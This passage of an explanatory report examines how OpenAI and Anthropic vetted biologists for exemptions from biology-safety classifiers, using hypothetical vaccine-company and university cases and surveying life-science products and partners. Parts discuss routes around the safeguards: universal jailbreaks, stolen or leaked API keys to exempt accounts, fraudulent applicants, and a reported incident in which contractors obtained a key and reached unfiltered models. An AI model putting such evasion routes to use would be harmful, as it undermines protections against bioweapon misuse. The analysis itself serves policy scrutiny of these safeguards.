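Other requests would be harder to classify. For example, the company might ask which mutations could let a virus escape a vaccine, so that it could update the vaccine. The purpose is defensive, but the answer could also help someone make the virus more dangerous. OpenAI might treat the request as dual-use research, which the exemption covers, or as one of the "other acute risks" that the exemption does not cover.

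The company would also have to accept continued monitoring. OpenAI screens GPT-5's answers for dangerous biology even for API customers whose contracts prevent it from storing those answers. Under the standard agreement, OpenAI can use a customer's material to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse, but it needs explicit consent to use the material to improve its products. The company would be responsible for everything its employees did under its account.

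If OpenAI turned the company down, its scientists would continue to receive general advice. The agreement forbids customers to bypass the safeguards, and repeated attempts to get fuller answers through the API could lead OpenAI to cut off the company's access to GPT-5. OpenAI says that an organisation that repeatedly triggers the high-risk thresholds receives an error and a warning email, and loses access if the requests continue, usually for seven days.

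If the company labels each user's requests with an identifier, OpenAI can also block a single scientist without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a legitimate researcher blocked by mistake could be shut out under that identifier permanently.

### A university virology group with individual subscriptions

The members of a hypothetical university virology group study the same virus as the vaccine company and have the same problem with their cultures, but they each pay for their own ChatGPT subscription. Their application would fail before OpenAI looked at their biosafety controls.

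The virologists have no services agreement with OpenAI. *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes OpenAI as saying that the May 2025 contract covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Team and other services for businesses and developers, but not services for consumers or individuals. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* made the same distinction. The virologists would also have no account representative to ask for an application. OpenAI offered them no way to show that their laboratory was as safe as the company's, even if it was.

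A university-wide contract could solve this problem. OpenAI's (2026) agreement with California State University lists the university's trustees as the customer, so a university can hold a service agreement. If the virologists' university had one, they could work through its account and ask the university to contact its OpenAI representative.

OpenAI's published terms do not say whether it would exempt an entire institution or only a particular laboratory. A university account might include thousands of students with no reason to see detailed virus protocols, so exempting all of them would defeat the purpose of vetting. Exempting only the virology group would make more sense, but OpenAI would need a reliable way to keep that group's access separate from everyone else's.

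Without a university contract, the group might try to buy ChatGPT Team or open an API account. Both come under the services agreement, and anyone who accepts it for an organisation must have legal authority to bind that organisation. The head of a research group may not have that authority. Even if the university approved the purchase, such a small customer might not get an account representative, and OpenAI might not regard it as a "select" institution. The virologists could not borrow a login from the vaccine company, because the agreement bars customers from sharing credentials and from reselling or leasing access.

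Requiring an institutional contract makes sense because it gives OpenAI a legally responsible organisation to deal with, and a university or company can discipline a scientist who misuses the model. An individual subscriber offers less protection, especially if someone steals the account. But a university's ChatGPT contract is little evidence of how safely its laboratories handle viruses, and the rule favours institutions that can afford one.

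Some researchers later described the same difficulty. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a 2026 discussion on OpenAI's forum, a user who identified as a virologist in Taiwan wrote that ChatGPT had refused to answer research questions on a personal account. OpenAI was offering trusted access by then, but the virologist's university had no institutional account through which to apply and no budget to buy one. A doctoral student in the United States, whose university department paid for a personal account, could not apply as an individual either. The student said they had already provided identification, and suggested that OpenAI verify individual researchers once a year.

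## What exemptions did Anthropic offer, and how did it vet customers?

Anthropic described a working system of exemptions when it first needed one, at the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It wrote that some users could use the model without the classifiers that blocked dangerous biology. OpenAI was still building its own scheme that August. Anthropic gave its system no name and explained it in a few short passages of two technical reports that most biologists would have had no reason to read.

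### The trusted-user clause

The exemptions rest on one of seven criteria that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required it to meet before releasing a model under the ASL-3 deployment standard. Anthropic must set criteria for when it may be appropriate to give trusted users a version of the model with reduced safeguards, and demonstrate that other controls "will provide equivalent levels of assurance". Anthropic suggested that these controls could combine vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and plans for responding to incidents.

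The second part is harder to satisfy, because a customer exempt from the classifiers has one less barrier to misuse and other controls have to compensate. Anthropic did not define "equivalent" or say how it would measure equivalence.

The clause matters more because another criterion, on red-teaming, covers only "generally accessible systems". Anthropic had to show by testing that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the public version of Claude, but it did not have to run the same tests on an exempt account.

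Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision. They had to share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, and to reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

The two May reports deal with different halves of the clause. In the report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic wrote that its access controls met the goal of setting criteria for trusted users, but did not mention equivalent assurance. In the longer safeguards report, Anthropic quoted the whole clause in an appendix and referred readers to a two-sentence section on access controls. Anthropic comes closest to a demonstration later in that report, when it considers how an attacker might exploit an exemption.

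### From vetting to exemption

According to the activation report, Anthropic offered exemptions to organisations with which it had "an established relationship". Its staff then checked three things:

- whether the organisation was legitimate
- whether it had basic security measures
- whether it had a history of complying with Anthropic's usage policy.

According to Anthropic's safeguards report, customers also had to have "legitimate business needs" that required access, and Anthropic vetted these users manually. In 2024 it had planned a slightly different test, based on the benefit of the intended use, and had given only safety testing as an example of a suitable project. A company can establish a business need more easily than a benefit to society. A university laboratory may have no business in the ordinary sense, though Anthropic probably didn't mean to exclude it.

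Anthropic left about as much unexplained as OpenAI did. It did not say how long a relationship had to last to count as established, what would count as basic security, or how long a decision would take.

The reports also differ on what a successful applicant received. In the activation report, Anthropic described "targeted exemptions from certain classifier actions", which suggests that some filtering stayed in place. For example, a vaccine maker might get answers about growing a virus while the classifiers still blocked questions about spreading one. In the safeguards report, Anthropic wrote of users whose access "isn't restricted" by the real-time classifiers, which suggests that they had no such filtering.

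The narrower reading fits better with another of Anthropic's terms. The company reserved the right to turn the classifiers back on if it found potential misuse or a breach of the "exemption scope", so each exemption presumably had a defined scope. But Anthropic did not publish an example of such a scope, and it used the broader wording again in 2026.

On either reading, the exemption applied only to the classifiers. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse dangerous weapons requests, and it did not say that exempt customers would get a model with different training. Claude could therefore still refuse an exempt virologist's question that no classifier had blocked. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised a less restricted model.

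Anthropic gave some participants in its own research a version of Claude without safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had this version of Claude. Anthropic argued that it needed to give "trusted parties" this access in limited cases to measure the most the model could do. A drug company with an exemption would not necessarily get the same version.

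Customers who reached Claude through another company's cloud service were supposed to face the same rules. Anthropic listed "uniform access controls" among its measures for such services. A drug company that bought Claude this way might still have had trouble showing an established relationship with Anthropic, since it would deal mainly with the cloud provider.

### Anthropic's case that exemptions were safe

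Anthropic assumed that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Its safeguards report lists seven ways an attacker might get that much help. Anthropic considered the most likely to be a publicly known universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that defeats the safeguards on most questions in a field.

The fourth was the abuse of a trusted user's exemption. An attacker might win approval by posing as a legitimate organisation, or might exploit a genuine customer, for instance by stealing its API key, the code that identifies a customer's software to Anthropic. Anthropic thought its vetting process put significant obstacles in the way of both and made this kind of abuse "overall unlikely". The process also included security requirements for trusted users, continuing checks on how they used the model, and searches for leaked keys. Anthropic paid outside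 firms to run these searches and to look in particular for markets selling keys from exempt organisations.

Anthropic also thought that exemptions could make the public model safer, because fewer people would have a reason to look for jailbreaks if blocked researchers could apply for an exception. This is plausible, since a virologist who finds a way past the filters and shares it with colleagues may also help an attacker. But it only works if Anthropic approves most of the researchers who need access before they resort to jailbreaks.

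The assumption about time also supports Anthropic's case, because a thief who needed a stolen key for weeks would give Anthropic that long to notice. But a key to an exempt account would be more useful to the thief than most jailbreaks. Anthropic found that jailbreaks usually made Claude's answers less complete, whereas an exempt account would give answers of normal quality.

Anthropic published much less about these controls than about its classifiers:

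| Control | Threat | What Anthropic published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Manual vetting | A false applicant | The criteria, but no approval rate and no test with fake applicants |
| Security requirements | Theft of a customer's key | That the requirements exist |
| Searches for leaked keys | Use of a stolen key | Who searches and where, but no findings |
| Monitoring of exempt customers | Misuse by a customer or a thief | That it continues after approval, but no detection rate |
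| Turning the classifiers back on | Further misuse after Anthropic notices a problem | Tests of the classifiers, but no case of doing this |

A public challenge tested an earlier set of Anthropic's classifiers by having people try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, only four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and that they averaged 50. The results don't transfer directly to Opus 4, but they give some idea of how much work an attacker would face.

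There is no such figure for the vetting. Anthropic could have produced one by paying people to apply on behalf of invented companies and recording how many were approved. Without such a test, the claim that vetting and monitoring give as much assurance as the classifiers rests on the judgement of Anthropic's staff. That judgement may be sound, and the public report is redacted, but even an approval rate would have given outsiders some idea of how strict the process was.

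Anthropic said it would judge its access controls over time by looking for reports of leaked credentials, especially from exempt organisations. This could reveal a stolen key put up for sale, but it would miss a fraudulent applicant who had passed the vetting and kept the key private.

Anthropic later became a little less confident. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, described the abuse of an exemption as "unlikely, though not implausible". The company expected to grant more exemptions over time and said it would have to keep improving the process. It had also put less effort into offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers look for misuse afterwards, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. It still listed monitoring trusted customers among its defences. The two may be separate systems, but Anthropic did not explain how it monitored trusted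 customers.

### The contractors without filters

The best evidence on how these controls could fail involves contractors rather than customers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025, when the company first used the classifiers, until April 2026, they did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. About 50,000 people, whom outside staffing firms had vetted, had access to these platforms. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these firms.

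A setting that Anthropic intended for internal use turned off both the filters' blocking and the logs that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the stored conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

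In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biology classifiers blocking its answers. Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip and then contained it within 90 minutes.

The contractors never went through customer vetting, so none of this shows that Anthropic vetted its customers badly. It does weaken the argument of May 2025 in two ways. Anthropic had treated exempt customers as the group that used Claude without classifiers, but a much larger group was also doing so under weaker checks. And when someone misused a key, the monitoring that was supposed to make misuse unlikely did not catch it first. The Next Web reported that Anthropic now thought it more likely that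 there were similar problems it had not yet found.

### How researchers learned of the exemptions

Few researchers needed an exemption during the first four months. On 5 September 2025, Anthropic was still applying the classifiers only to the Claude Opus 4 family, so a biologist could avoid them by choosing another current model.

That changed at the end of the month, when Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* announced a model with ASL-3 protections and recommended it "for all uses", both in the app and through the API. Researchers who followed this advice would encounter the classifiers in their everyday model.

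Anthropic mentioned the exemptions at the bottom of two help pages about the new filters. On the page for software developers, it told people "building applications for scientific research or dual-use technology fields" that it had access controls for vetted users, and advised them to contact API support about exemptions. On the page for Claude app users, it gave similar advice to anyone working in scientific research who needed access for legitimate purposes, but did not use the word "exemption".

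Anthropic's May reports gave the criteria for vetting customers, but the help pages did not repeat them. There was no application form either. Customers applied through the API support team, which also handled complaints about wrongly blocked requests, so applications and complaints might have arrived in the same queue.

Inviting people who build applications also left a gap in vetting, because a company that builds a research tool on Claude passes the model's answers to users Anthropic has not vetted. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes such a case. Anthropic found requests coming through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. Some researchers had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Whether or not the platform had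 an exemption, checking its legitimacy and security would have revealed little about its users.

### The changes of November 2025

Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that it had tightened the system on 19 November 2025. Before then, a large organisation that passed the checks received an exemption for everyone in it. After the change, Anthropic still reviewed the whole organisation's security but exempted only employees who could show that they needed an exemption.

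Each exempt person adds an account that someone could steal or misuse. If each account independently has a probability *q* of being compromised in a year, the chance that at least one of *n* accounts is compromised is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a hypothetical *q* of 1 in 10,000, the chance is about 1 per cent for 100 accounts and 63 per cent for 10,000. In practice, accounts at one company are not independent because they share the same security, and most thieves would have no interest in biology. Even so, exempting 100 virologists instead of a staff of 10,000 removes most of the opportunities for theft or misuse.

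The same month, Anthropic began to assess whether an organisation's activities, or its plans for Claude, could substantially increase the overall risk of harm. The three checks it had published in May covered who the customer was and how it behaved, but did not directly address the danger of the research itself. A legitimate, secure and well-behaved laboratory could have passed them while planning to make a virus more transmissible.

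Anthropic withheld part of the new criteria for public safety reasons, so it is unclear how it weighed a project's danger against its value. The laboratories that would gain most from an exemption often work with the most dangerous organisms, so a strict test of harm could exclude them.

### The vaccine company under Anthropic's terms

The hypothetical vaccine company from the previous section also has an enterprise contract with Anthropic. In October 2025 its virologists ask Claude Sonnet 4.5 why their virus is growing poorly, and the classifiers block the question. They can immediately ask Sonnet 4 instead, without vetting. If the older model's answer isn't good enough, the company can ask for an exemption.

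A vaccine manufacturer has a good chance of meeting the published criteria. Its contract should help show an established relationship, its legitimacy is easy to confirm, and it is likely to have a security department that can answer questions about stolen passwords and keys. Its compliance history is less certain. A company that signed up last month has hardly any, and Anthropic did not say whether earlier blocks by the classifiers would count against an applicant. If they did, the virologists who most need an exemption would have the worst records, because the classifiers would have blocked them most often.

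A company applying to Anthropic might get less credit for its containment laboratories and trained staff than it would from OpenAI, which listed biosafety controls among the things it considered. Anthropic's published criteria covered information security but not biosafety. This is consistent with its main worry about exemptions, that the wrong person would get hold of one. Biosafety controls are more relevant to the risk of an accident in the applicant's laboratory.

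If Anthropic approved the application in October, the exemption could cover the whole company. After 19 November, the company would have to show which employees needed it, so the virologists would probably qualify and the sales staff would not.

The classifiers should then let the question about the failing culture through, although Claude might still decline some requests because of its training. Whether they would allow the harder question, about which mutations could help a virus escape a vaccine, would depend on the scope of the exemption. If Anthropic exempted the company only from certain classifier actions, the company would be wise to raise this work in its application. Asking later, outside the agreed scope, could lead Anthropic to turn the filters back on. OpenAI's terms also left it unclear whether such a question would be allowed.

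A company like this had a realistic chance of approval. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that one unnamed major life-science company could use up to 10,000 exemptions.

### The university group under Anthropic's terms

The university virologists, who each pay for their own Claude subscription, would get further than they did with OpenAI, though perhaps not by much. On its help page for app users, Anthropic did not ask for a service agreement, and it invited people who work in scientific research and have a legitimate purpose, as the virologists do, to write to its support team.

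The virologists' first difficulty would be the vetting, because the criteria in the activation report were designed for organisations. Anthropic could easily confirm that the university exists, but the university is not its customer. The virologists could show months of paid subscriptions without a violation, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would accept that as an established relationship. Basic security would be harder to show, because each of them uses a personal account that the university does not manage and could not shut down if someone stole it.

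Anthropic would most likely ask them to apply through their university or to open an account for the laboratory. Universities should have become easier to approve in November, when Anthropic moved to individual exemptions and could exempt only the virologists. But a new laboratory account would have no compliance history, so the laboratory might have to wait before applying.

If Anthropic turned them down or did not reply, the group could still fall back on Sonnet 4.

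In 2026, Anthropic made the route more formal by introducing Verification Programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. *Claude Mythos access* has a sign-up form for people who want to use Anthropic's Mythos models, and Anthropic promises to contact them if their organisation may be eligible.

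## Did the enterprise life-science products of 2025 unlock restricted biology?

Nothing Anthropic or OpenAI published in 2025 shows that customers got fuller answers about dual-use biology by buying a life-science product. Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences in October with links to laboratory software and help from specialists. OpenAI supplied drug and laboratory companies with ChatGPT, its API and, in one case, a custom model. Neither company said its biology safeguards would be looser for these customers. Some customers may have had exemptions under separate arrangements, but nobody disclosed any.

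### What came with Claude for Life Sciences

Before Claude for Life Sciences launched on 20 October 2025, scientists mostly used Claude for single tasks, such as writing statistical code or summarising papers. Anthropic wanted Claude to support drug development from early discovery to sale. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, the company's head of life sciences, told CNBC that Anthropic hoped Claude would be used for a sizeable share of life-science work worldwide, as it already was for coding, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic takes aim at biotech with Claude for Life Sciences* (2025).

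The product ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released to the public three weeks earlier. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025) reported that it involved no new models, although SiliconANGLE's description of it as a dedicated version of Claude for researchers could suggest otherwise.

The main additions were connectors, which let Claude use other services directly:

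- Benchling holds a laboratory's experiments and notebooks. Claude can answer questions about them and link back to the original records.
- BioRender supplies scientific figures, icons and templates.
- PubMed gives access to millions of biomedical papers.
- Scholar Gateway, from the publisher Wiley, provides peer-reviewed articles.
- Synapse.org lets scientists share and analyse data in public or private projects.
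- 10x Genomics lets researchers ask in ordinary language for analyses of single cells and of where cells sit in a tissue.

Anthropic also supplied a "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that helps Claude do a particular task consistently. The first skill checks the quality of single-cell RNA sequencing data, which records the genes that are active in each of thousands of cells. Some readings come from damaged cells or from droplets that captured no cell, and laboratories routinely remove them before drawing conclusions, whatever they study. Anthropic's product page, *Claude for Life Science Teams*, gives a sample request to keep only cells with between 200 and 6,000 detected genes and no more than 15 per cent mitochondrial content, since a high level often means that a cell is dying.

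Customers also got a library of prompts and hands-on support from Anthropic's specialists. Buntz reported that the package included higher usage limits for research and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

In a demonstration, a scientist compared two dosing plans for a new drug. Claude fetched the data from Benchling, built the tables, updated the records and produced a study report for regulators. Anthropic said this took minutes instead of days. Kauderer-Abrams cautioned that AI could not speed up clinical trials themselves.

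### What the Protocol QA score measures

Anthropic promoted the product by citing Sonnet 4.5's score of 0.83 on Protocol QA, a test of how well a model understands laboratory protocols. Humans scored 0.79 and the older Sonnet 4 scored 0.74.

Protocol QA tests models on written procedures. It is part of LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions from the research organisation FutureHouse. Recognising a correct answer is easier than producing one. When OpenAI asked its models in July to fix protocol errors without a list of options, all of them did worse than the median expert. LAB-Bench's 2026 successor uses free-response tasks in more realistic settings, according to *K-Bench* (2026), a study of requests that scientists send to AI agents. Sonnet 4.5's lead over humans on Protocol QA is therefore weak evidence of how well it would guide someone through a failing experiment.

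The gap between the two Claude models matters more to a blocked researcher, whom Anthropic advised to switch to Sonnet 4. On this test, that meant moving from a model slightly above the human baseline to one slightly below it.

AI developers also use LAB-Bench questions to judge how dangerous a model is, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* explains. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists results from part of LAB-Bench under biological risk, treating skill with protocols as a possible hazard, although another document presented it as a selling point. A high score shows that the model can answer such questions, but the classifiers determine whether a customer sees the answers.

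### Who the named organisations were

Anthropic and the launch-day press named many organisations, but few of them were laboratories that might want restricted answers:

| Role | Organisations | Connection to Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmaceutical customers | Sanofi, Novo Nordisk, AbbVie, Genmab | Used Claude in their own work or planned to |
| Research body | Broad Institute | Worked on a research platform with agents built on Claude |
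| Tool makers | Benchling, BioRender, Wiley, 10x Genomics | Linked their services to Claude |
| Consultancies and other advisers | Caylent, Deloitte, Accenture, KPMG, PwC, Quantium, Slalom, Tribe AI, Turing | Helped organisations adopt Claude |
| Cloud sellers | Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud | Sold Claude through their marketplaces, though Google's listing was still to come at launch |

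The Broad Institute, a large biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, was working with the software company Manifold on a new version of its Terra platform. Manifold's agents ran on Claude, but the institute did not describe using the package itself.

One tool maker, Benchling (2025), announced that a customer's existing permissions and audit logs would carry over when its scientists used Benchling through Claude. These permissions control which employees can see which company records and do not affect which questions about viruses Claude will answer.

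### The customers' results

The best-known result came from Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the diabetes drug Ozempic. After a clinical trial, a drug company writes a clinical study report, which can run to 300 pages. Novo Nordisk's writers had averaged 2.3 of these reports a year. The company built NovoScribe, a system that uses Claude to draft documents from trial data and text that experts have approved.

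Novo Nordisk said the system cut the time to produce clinical study documentation from more than ten weeks to ten minutes, according to Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*. The company also claimed that the system cut the resources needed to write test protocols for its medical devices by 95 per cent.

These are the company's own claims, published by its suppliers, and sources differ on how long a report took before. *From 12 weeks to 10 minutes*, by MongoDB, whose database software NovoScribe uses, gives 12 weeks, while Wallstreetcn's *AI has gained recognition from pharmaceutical giants* (2025) gives about 15. Novo Nordisk's digitalisation director said that Claude had cut the writing time for study reports by 90 per cent, which would reduce a ten-week job to about a week, not ten minutes. The ten-minute figure probably covers only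 the machine's part of the work, since people still review and approve each report.

The Wallstreetcn article appeared in February 2025, almost eight months before Anthropic launched Claude for Life Sciences. Novo Nordisk therefore achieved its result with the ordinary Claude models of the time, before Anthropic had introduced its biology classifiers.

The other pharmaceutical customers gave fewer figures. Sanofi said that most of its staff used Claude every day through an internal assistant called Concierge, and later put the number at roughly 60,000 employees in departments from research to human resources. AbbVie used Claude in a system for serving doctors and other health professionals. Genmab, which develops cancer drugs, described benefits it still expected. Its chief medical officer, Tahamtan Ahmadi, said in Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* that the partnership "will empower"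 Genmab's teams to spend more time on scientific work.

None of these uses obviously requires the kind of biology that the classifiers block. The same is true of the use described by Cepheid, a later customer that works much closer to dangerous pathogens. Cepheid makes a test that detects a strain of Ebola, but it described using Claude to draft regulatory documents for new diagnostics.

### Did any customer receive an exemption?

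In its launch announcement for Claude for Life Sciences, Anthropic described tools, support and partners but did not mention the classifiers or any exemption from them. Sonnet 4.5's ASL-3 protections applied whether or not the user worked in a laboratory. Requests for exemptions went to Anthropic's API support team, while enquiries about Claude for Life Sciences went to the sales team, so a drug company could buy the package without asking for an exemption.

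No known document from 2025 identifies a named customer as having an exemption. Benchling did not claim one in its press release, nor did the pharmaceutical companies in their published statements. In September, Anthropic began a post about biological risk by praising the work that Benchling and Biomni, a research tool that automates biological analysis, were doing with Claude. Anthropic cited them as examples of AI's benefits and did not explain how the safeguards applied to either.

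Anthropic's later sales terms also suggest that the product was separate from the exemption. By late 2026 the company included the life-science connectors and skills in its Pro plan, an ordinary individual subscription. If the connectors had brought an exemption, any Pro subscriber could have had one. Anthropic also advertised the product as "built with biosafety guardrails".

Some customers may have been exempt in 2025 without any public mention of it. The unnamed life-science company that could use up to 10,000 exemptions might be on the launch list. Sanofi would be a plausible applicant, since it makes vaccines. But a company with an exemption would have obtained it by passing Anthropic's vetting, not just by buying the connectors.

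With this package, the hypothetical vaccine company from the earlier sections could have used Claude to find every notebook entry about the failing virus culture, compare the conditions and chart the yields. But its virologists needed a corrected protocol, and the classifiers could still have blocked that answer.

The connector might even cause more blocks, because a notebook entry about a dangerous virus could trigger the classifiers when the scientist had asked only for a summary. Anthropic did not publish figures on how often this happened.

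A company that develops diabetes drugs or cancer treatments would have triggered the filters much less often, and the package could save it time without an exemption. That may be why Anthropic could sell it widely while keeping the restrictions in place. Fuller answers would have most helped a much smaller group, including vaccine makers and laboratories that study infectious disease.

### Free credits from AI for Science

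Anthropic's AI for Science programme started on 5 May 2025 and offered free API credits to researchers at institutions, with a particular focus on biology. It cannot have begun as a way to help biologists blocked by the company's classifiers, because Anthropic first activated them 17 days later.

Successful applicants received up to $20,000 in credits for six months, according to Anthropic's help page. Auburn University's *Anthropic AI for Science Funding Program*, a notice sent to a mailing list in May 2025, gives the same terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches "AI for Science" grant program* reported $20,000 per month, six times as much, which appears to be a mistake.

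The credits could pay for a great deal of work. Software measures text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and Sonnet 4.5 cost $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million tokens of output. A request with 10,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output would cost:

(10,000 × $3 + 2,000 × $15) / 1,000,000 = $0.06

At that price, $20,000 would pay for about 333,000 requests. A laboratory analysing a huge collection of papers might need that many, but more requests would not help a virologist whose questions are blocked.

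Applicants had to work in academia or for a non-profit organisation and belong to a research institution. Anthropic assessed applications on the first Monday of each month. It considered the scientific merit of the project, the team's credentials, the likely impact and whether Claude was suited to the task. It did not reply individually to applicants it turned down.

Anthropic also screened each proposal to ensure that the research "could not enable harmful applications". It calls this a biosecurity assessment in the programme's official rules, last updated in August 2026. The rules also exclude residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic did not publish the standard it used for the assessment or the number of projects it rejected on biosecurity grounds.

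Anthropic used the screening to avoid paying for dangerous research, although it resembles the vetting for an exemption. The programme covered only Anthropic's standard models and gave no exemption from the usage policy, even to researchers who wanted to test the safeguards by attacking them. Anthropic reserved its non-public models for a very small number of partners who tested them before release.

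The hypothetical university virologists could have applied, since the programme was designed for academic researchers. But the biosecurity assessment might have counted against a project on a dangerous virus, and even if they had won the credits, the same classifiers would have screened their questions.

The programme grew but did not change in this respect. Anthropic had backed hundreds of projects by late 2026, and in an announcement that year it offered up to $50,000 per project. It also said that biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus-class models for now, because its newer Fable models blocked professional questions about biology and drug development. A separate access programme was to deal with those restrictions.

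### OpenAI's commercial partners

In 2025, OpenAI worked with companies one at a time rather than offering a single product like Claude for Life Sciences. The three best-documented cases involved quite different kinds of access.

#### Thermo Fisher Scientific

Thermo Fisher sells laboratory equipment and runs clinical trials for drug companies. Four days before Anthropic's launch, it announced that it would build OpenAI's API into its product development, customer service and operations, and give its staff ChatGPT Enterprise (Thermo Fisher Scientific, 2025).

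Thermo Fisher's first big target was PPD, its clinical research business, where it hoped to shorten trials. It also wanted to identify treatments likely to fail, so that customers could spend their money on better ones. The two companies did not say that any biology safeguards had been relaxed. Most of the work they described involved managing trials and analysing results, where an exemption from those safeguards would probably make little difference.

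#### Retro Biosciences

The collaboration with Retro Biosciences, a start-up that works on ageing, comes closest to special access because Retro used a model that was not available to the public. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025) describes the model, GPT-4b micro, which began as a smaller version of GPT-4o. OpenAI trained it further, mostly on protein sequences but also on biological text and data on the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Scientists could then ask it for a protein with particular properties.

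Retro used it to redesign two of the Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. With the natural versions, typically fewer than one cell in a thousand converts, and the process can take three weeks or more.

The researchers first asked the model for new versions of one of the proteins, SOX2, and tested them in human skin and connective-tissue cells. More than 30 per cent of the designs switched on stem-cell markers better than the natural protein did, while the usual success rate is below 10 per cent. On average, the designs differed from natural SOX2 by more than 100 of its 317 amino acids. For the second protein, KLF4, nearly half of the model's designs beat the best mixtures from the first round.

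The best redesigned proteins raised the markers more than 50-fold. The multiple looks large partly because the natural proteins perform badly, but a further test supports the result. That test used a different delivery method and cells from three donors aged over 50, and more than 30 per cent of the cells began to show key markers within seven days. OpenAI and Retro reported these results themselves, and OpenAI disclosed that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was an investor in Retro.

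OpenAI did not say that it had relaxed any safeguards for Retro. It described GPT-4b micro as a research model that was "not broadly available", but we cannot infer from this what it would refuse to design. There may have been little to relax, because Retro made the main finding in early 2025, months before OpenAI first applied its High capability safeguards to a model. Redesigning human proteins to rejuvenate cells is also very different from growing a virus. The project shows that OpenAI was willing to build a specialised biology model for a partner, but it is not evidence that a drug company could get unrestricted answers from ChatGPT.

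#### Moderna

Moderna is a vaccine company with an enterprise contract, so it would have met the one clear condition for OpenAI's special access program. But OpenAI's *Accelerating the development of life-saving treatments* dates their partnership to early 2023, when Moderna built an internal chatbot on OpenAI's API. Moderna later moved to ChatGPT Enterprise, an expansion Hagen describes in *OpenAI expands partnership with Moderna for customizable GPTs*.

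Within two months of adopting ChatGPT Enterprise, Moderna had 750 custom versions of ChatGPT, each set up for a particular task. One summarised contracts for employees in any department. Another, a pilot called Dose ID, analysed clinical data to check the vaccine dose a study team had chosen. It applied standard criteria, gave its reasons and drew charts for the team to review.

Dose ID uses an AI model to help a vaccine maker decide how much of an existing vaccine to give, a task that does not involve restricted biology. OpenAI and Moderna did not disclose any looser safeguards for the earlier stages, when scientists study the virus itself.

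In April 2026 OpenAI included Moderna and Thermo Fisher among the "qualified customers" for its restricted GPT-Rosalind model, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Both companies got access through a trusted access program with its own conditions on research purpose, security and governance, which neither company's earlier announcement with OpenAI had mentioned.

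## What did Google, Microsoft, xAI and other developers offer?

Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, also tightened their biology safeguards in 2025, but neither gave vetted biologists a way to apply for fuller answers. xAI reserved the right to exempt trusted users but gave few other details. Google gave scientists early access to a new research tool. Microsoft helped design a scheme in which an outside body vets applicants for access to research data, not to answers from a model.

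### Google's AI co-scientist

Google announced its AI co-scientist on 19 February 2025, three months before Anthropic first used its biology classifiers. The system proposes hypotheses for scientists to test. *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis and Natarajan, 2025) describes it as a group of AI agents with different jobs, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 model.

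A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. One agent drafts hypotheses from the published literature, another criticises them as a peer reviewer would, and a third stages debates between pairs of hypotheses. Each hypothesis gains or loses points under Elo, a rating system used in chess, and a fourth agent combines and improves the highest-rated ones. The scientist receives the best hypotheses, an overview of the research and suggested experimental protocols.

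To test the co-scientist, seven experts set 15 problems in their own fields and gave their best guesses at the answers. The system's hypotheses scored higher the longer it ran, and eventually surpassed the experts' guesses and other AI models' answers. The system scored the answers itself, so this is weak evidence. Experts who judged the results for 11 of the problems also preferred the co-scientist's work, though Gottweis and Natarajan acknowledge that the sample was small.

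Google's partners also checked some of the ideas in the laboratory:

- **Leukaemia.** The system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. In tests on several lines of cancer cells, the drugs reduced the cells' viability at doses that a patient could plausibly receive.
- **Liver fibrosis.** It proposed new targets for drugs against scarring of the liver. Treatments aimed at these targets showed promising activity in organoids, small three-dimensional cultures of human liver cells.
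- **Antimicrobial resistance.** Researchers at Imperial College London asked how a family of mobile genetic elements had come to exist in many species of bacteria. The system proposed that the elements attach themselves to the tails of different bacteria-infecting viruses. The researchers had already shown this in experiments but had not yet published it.

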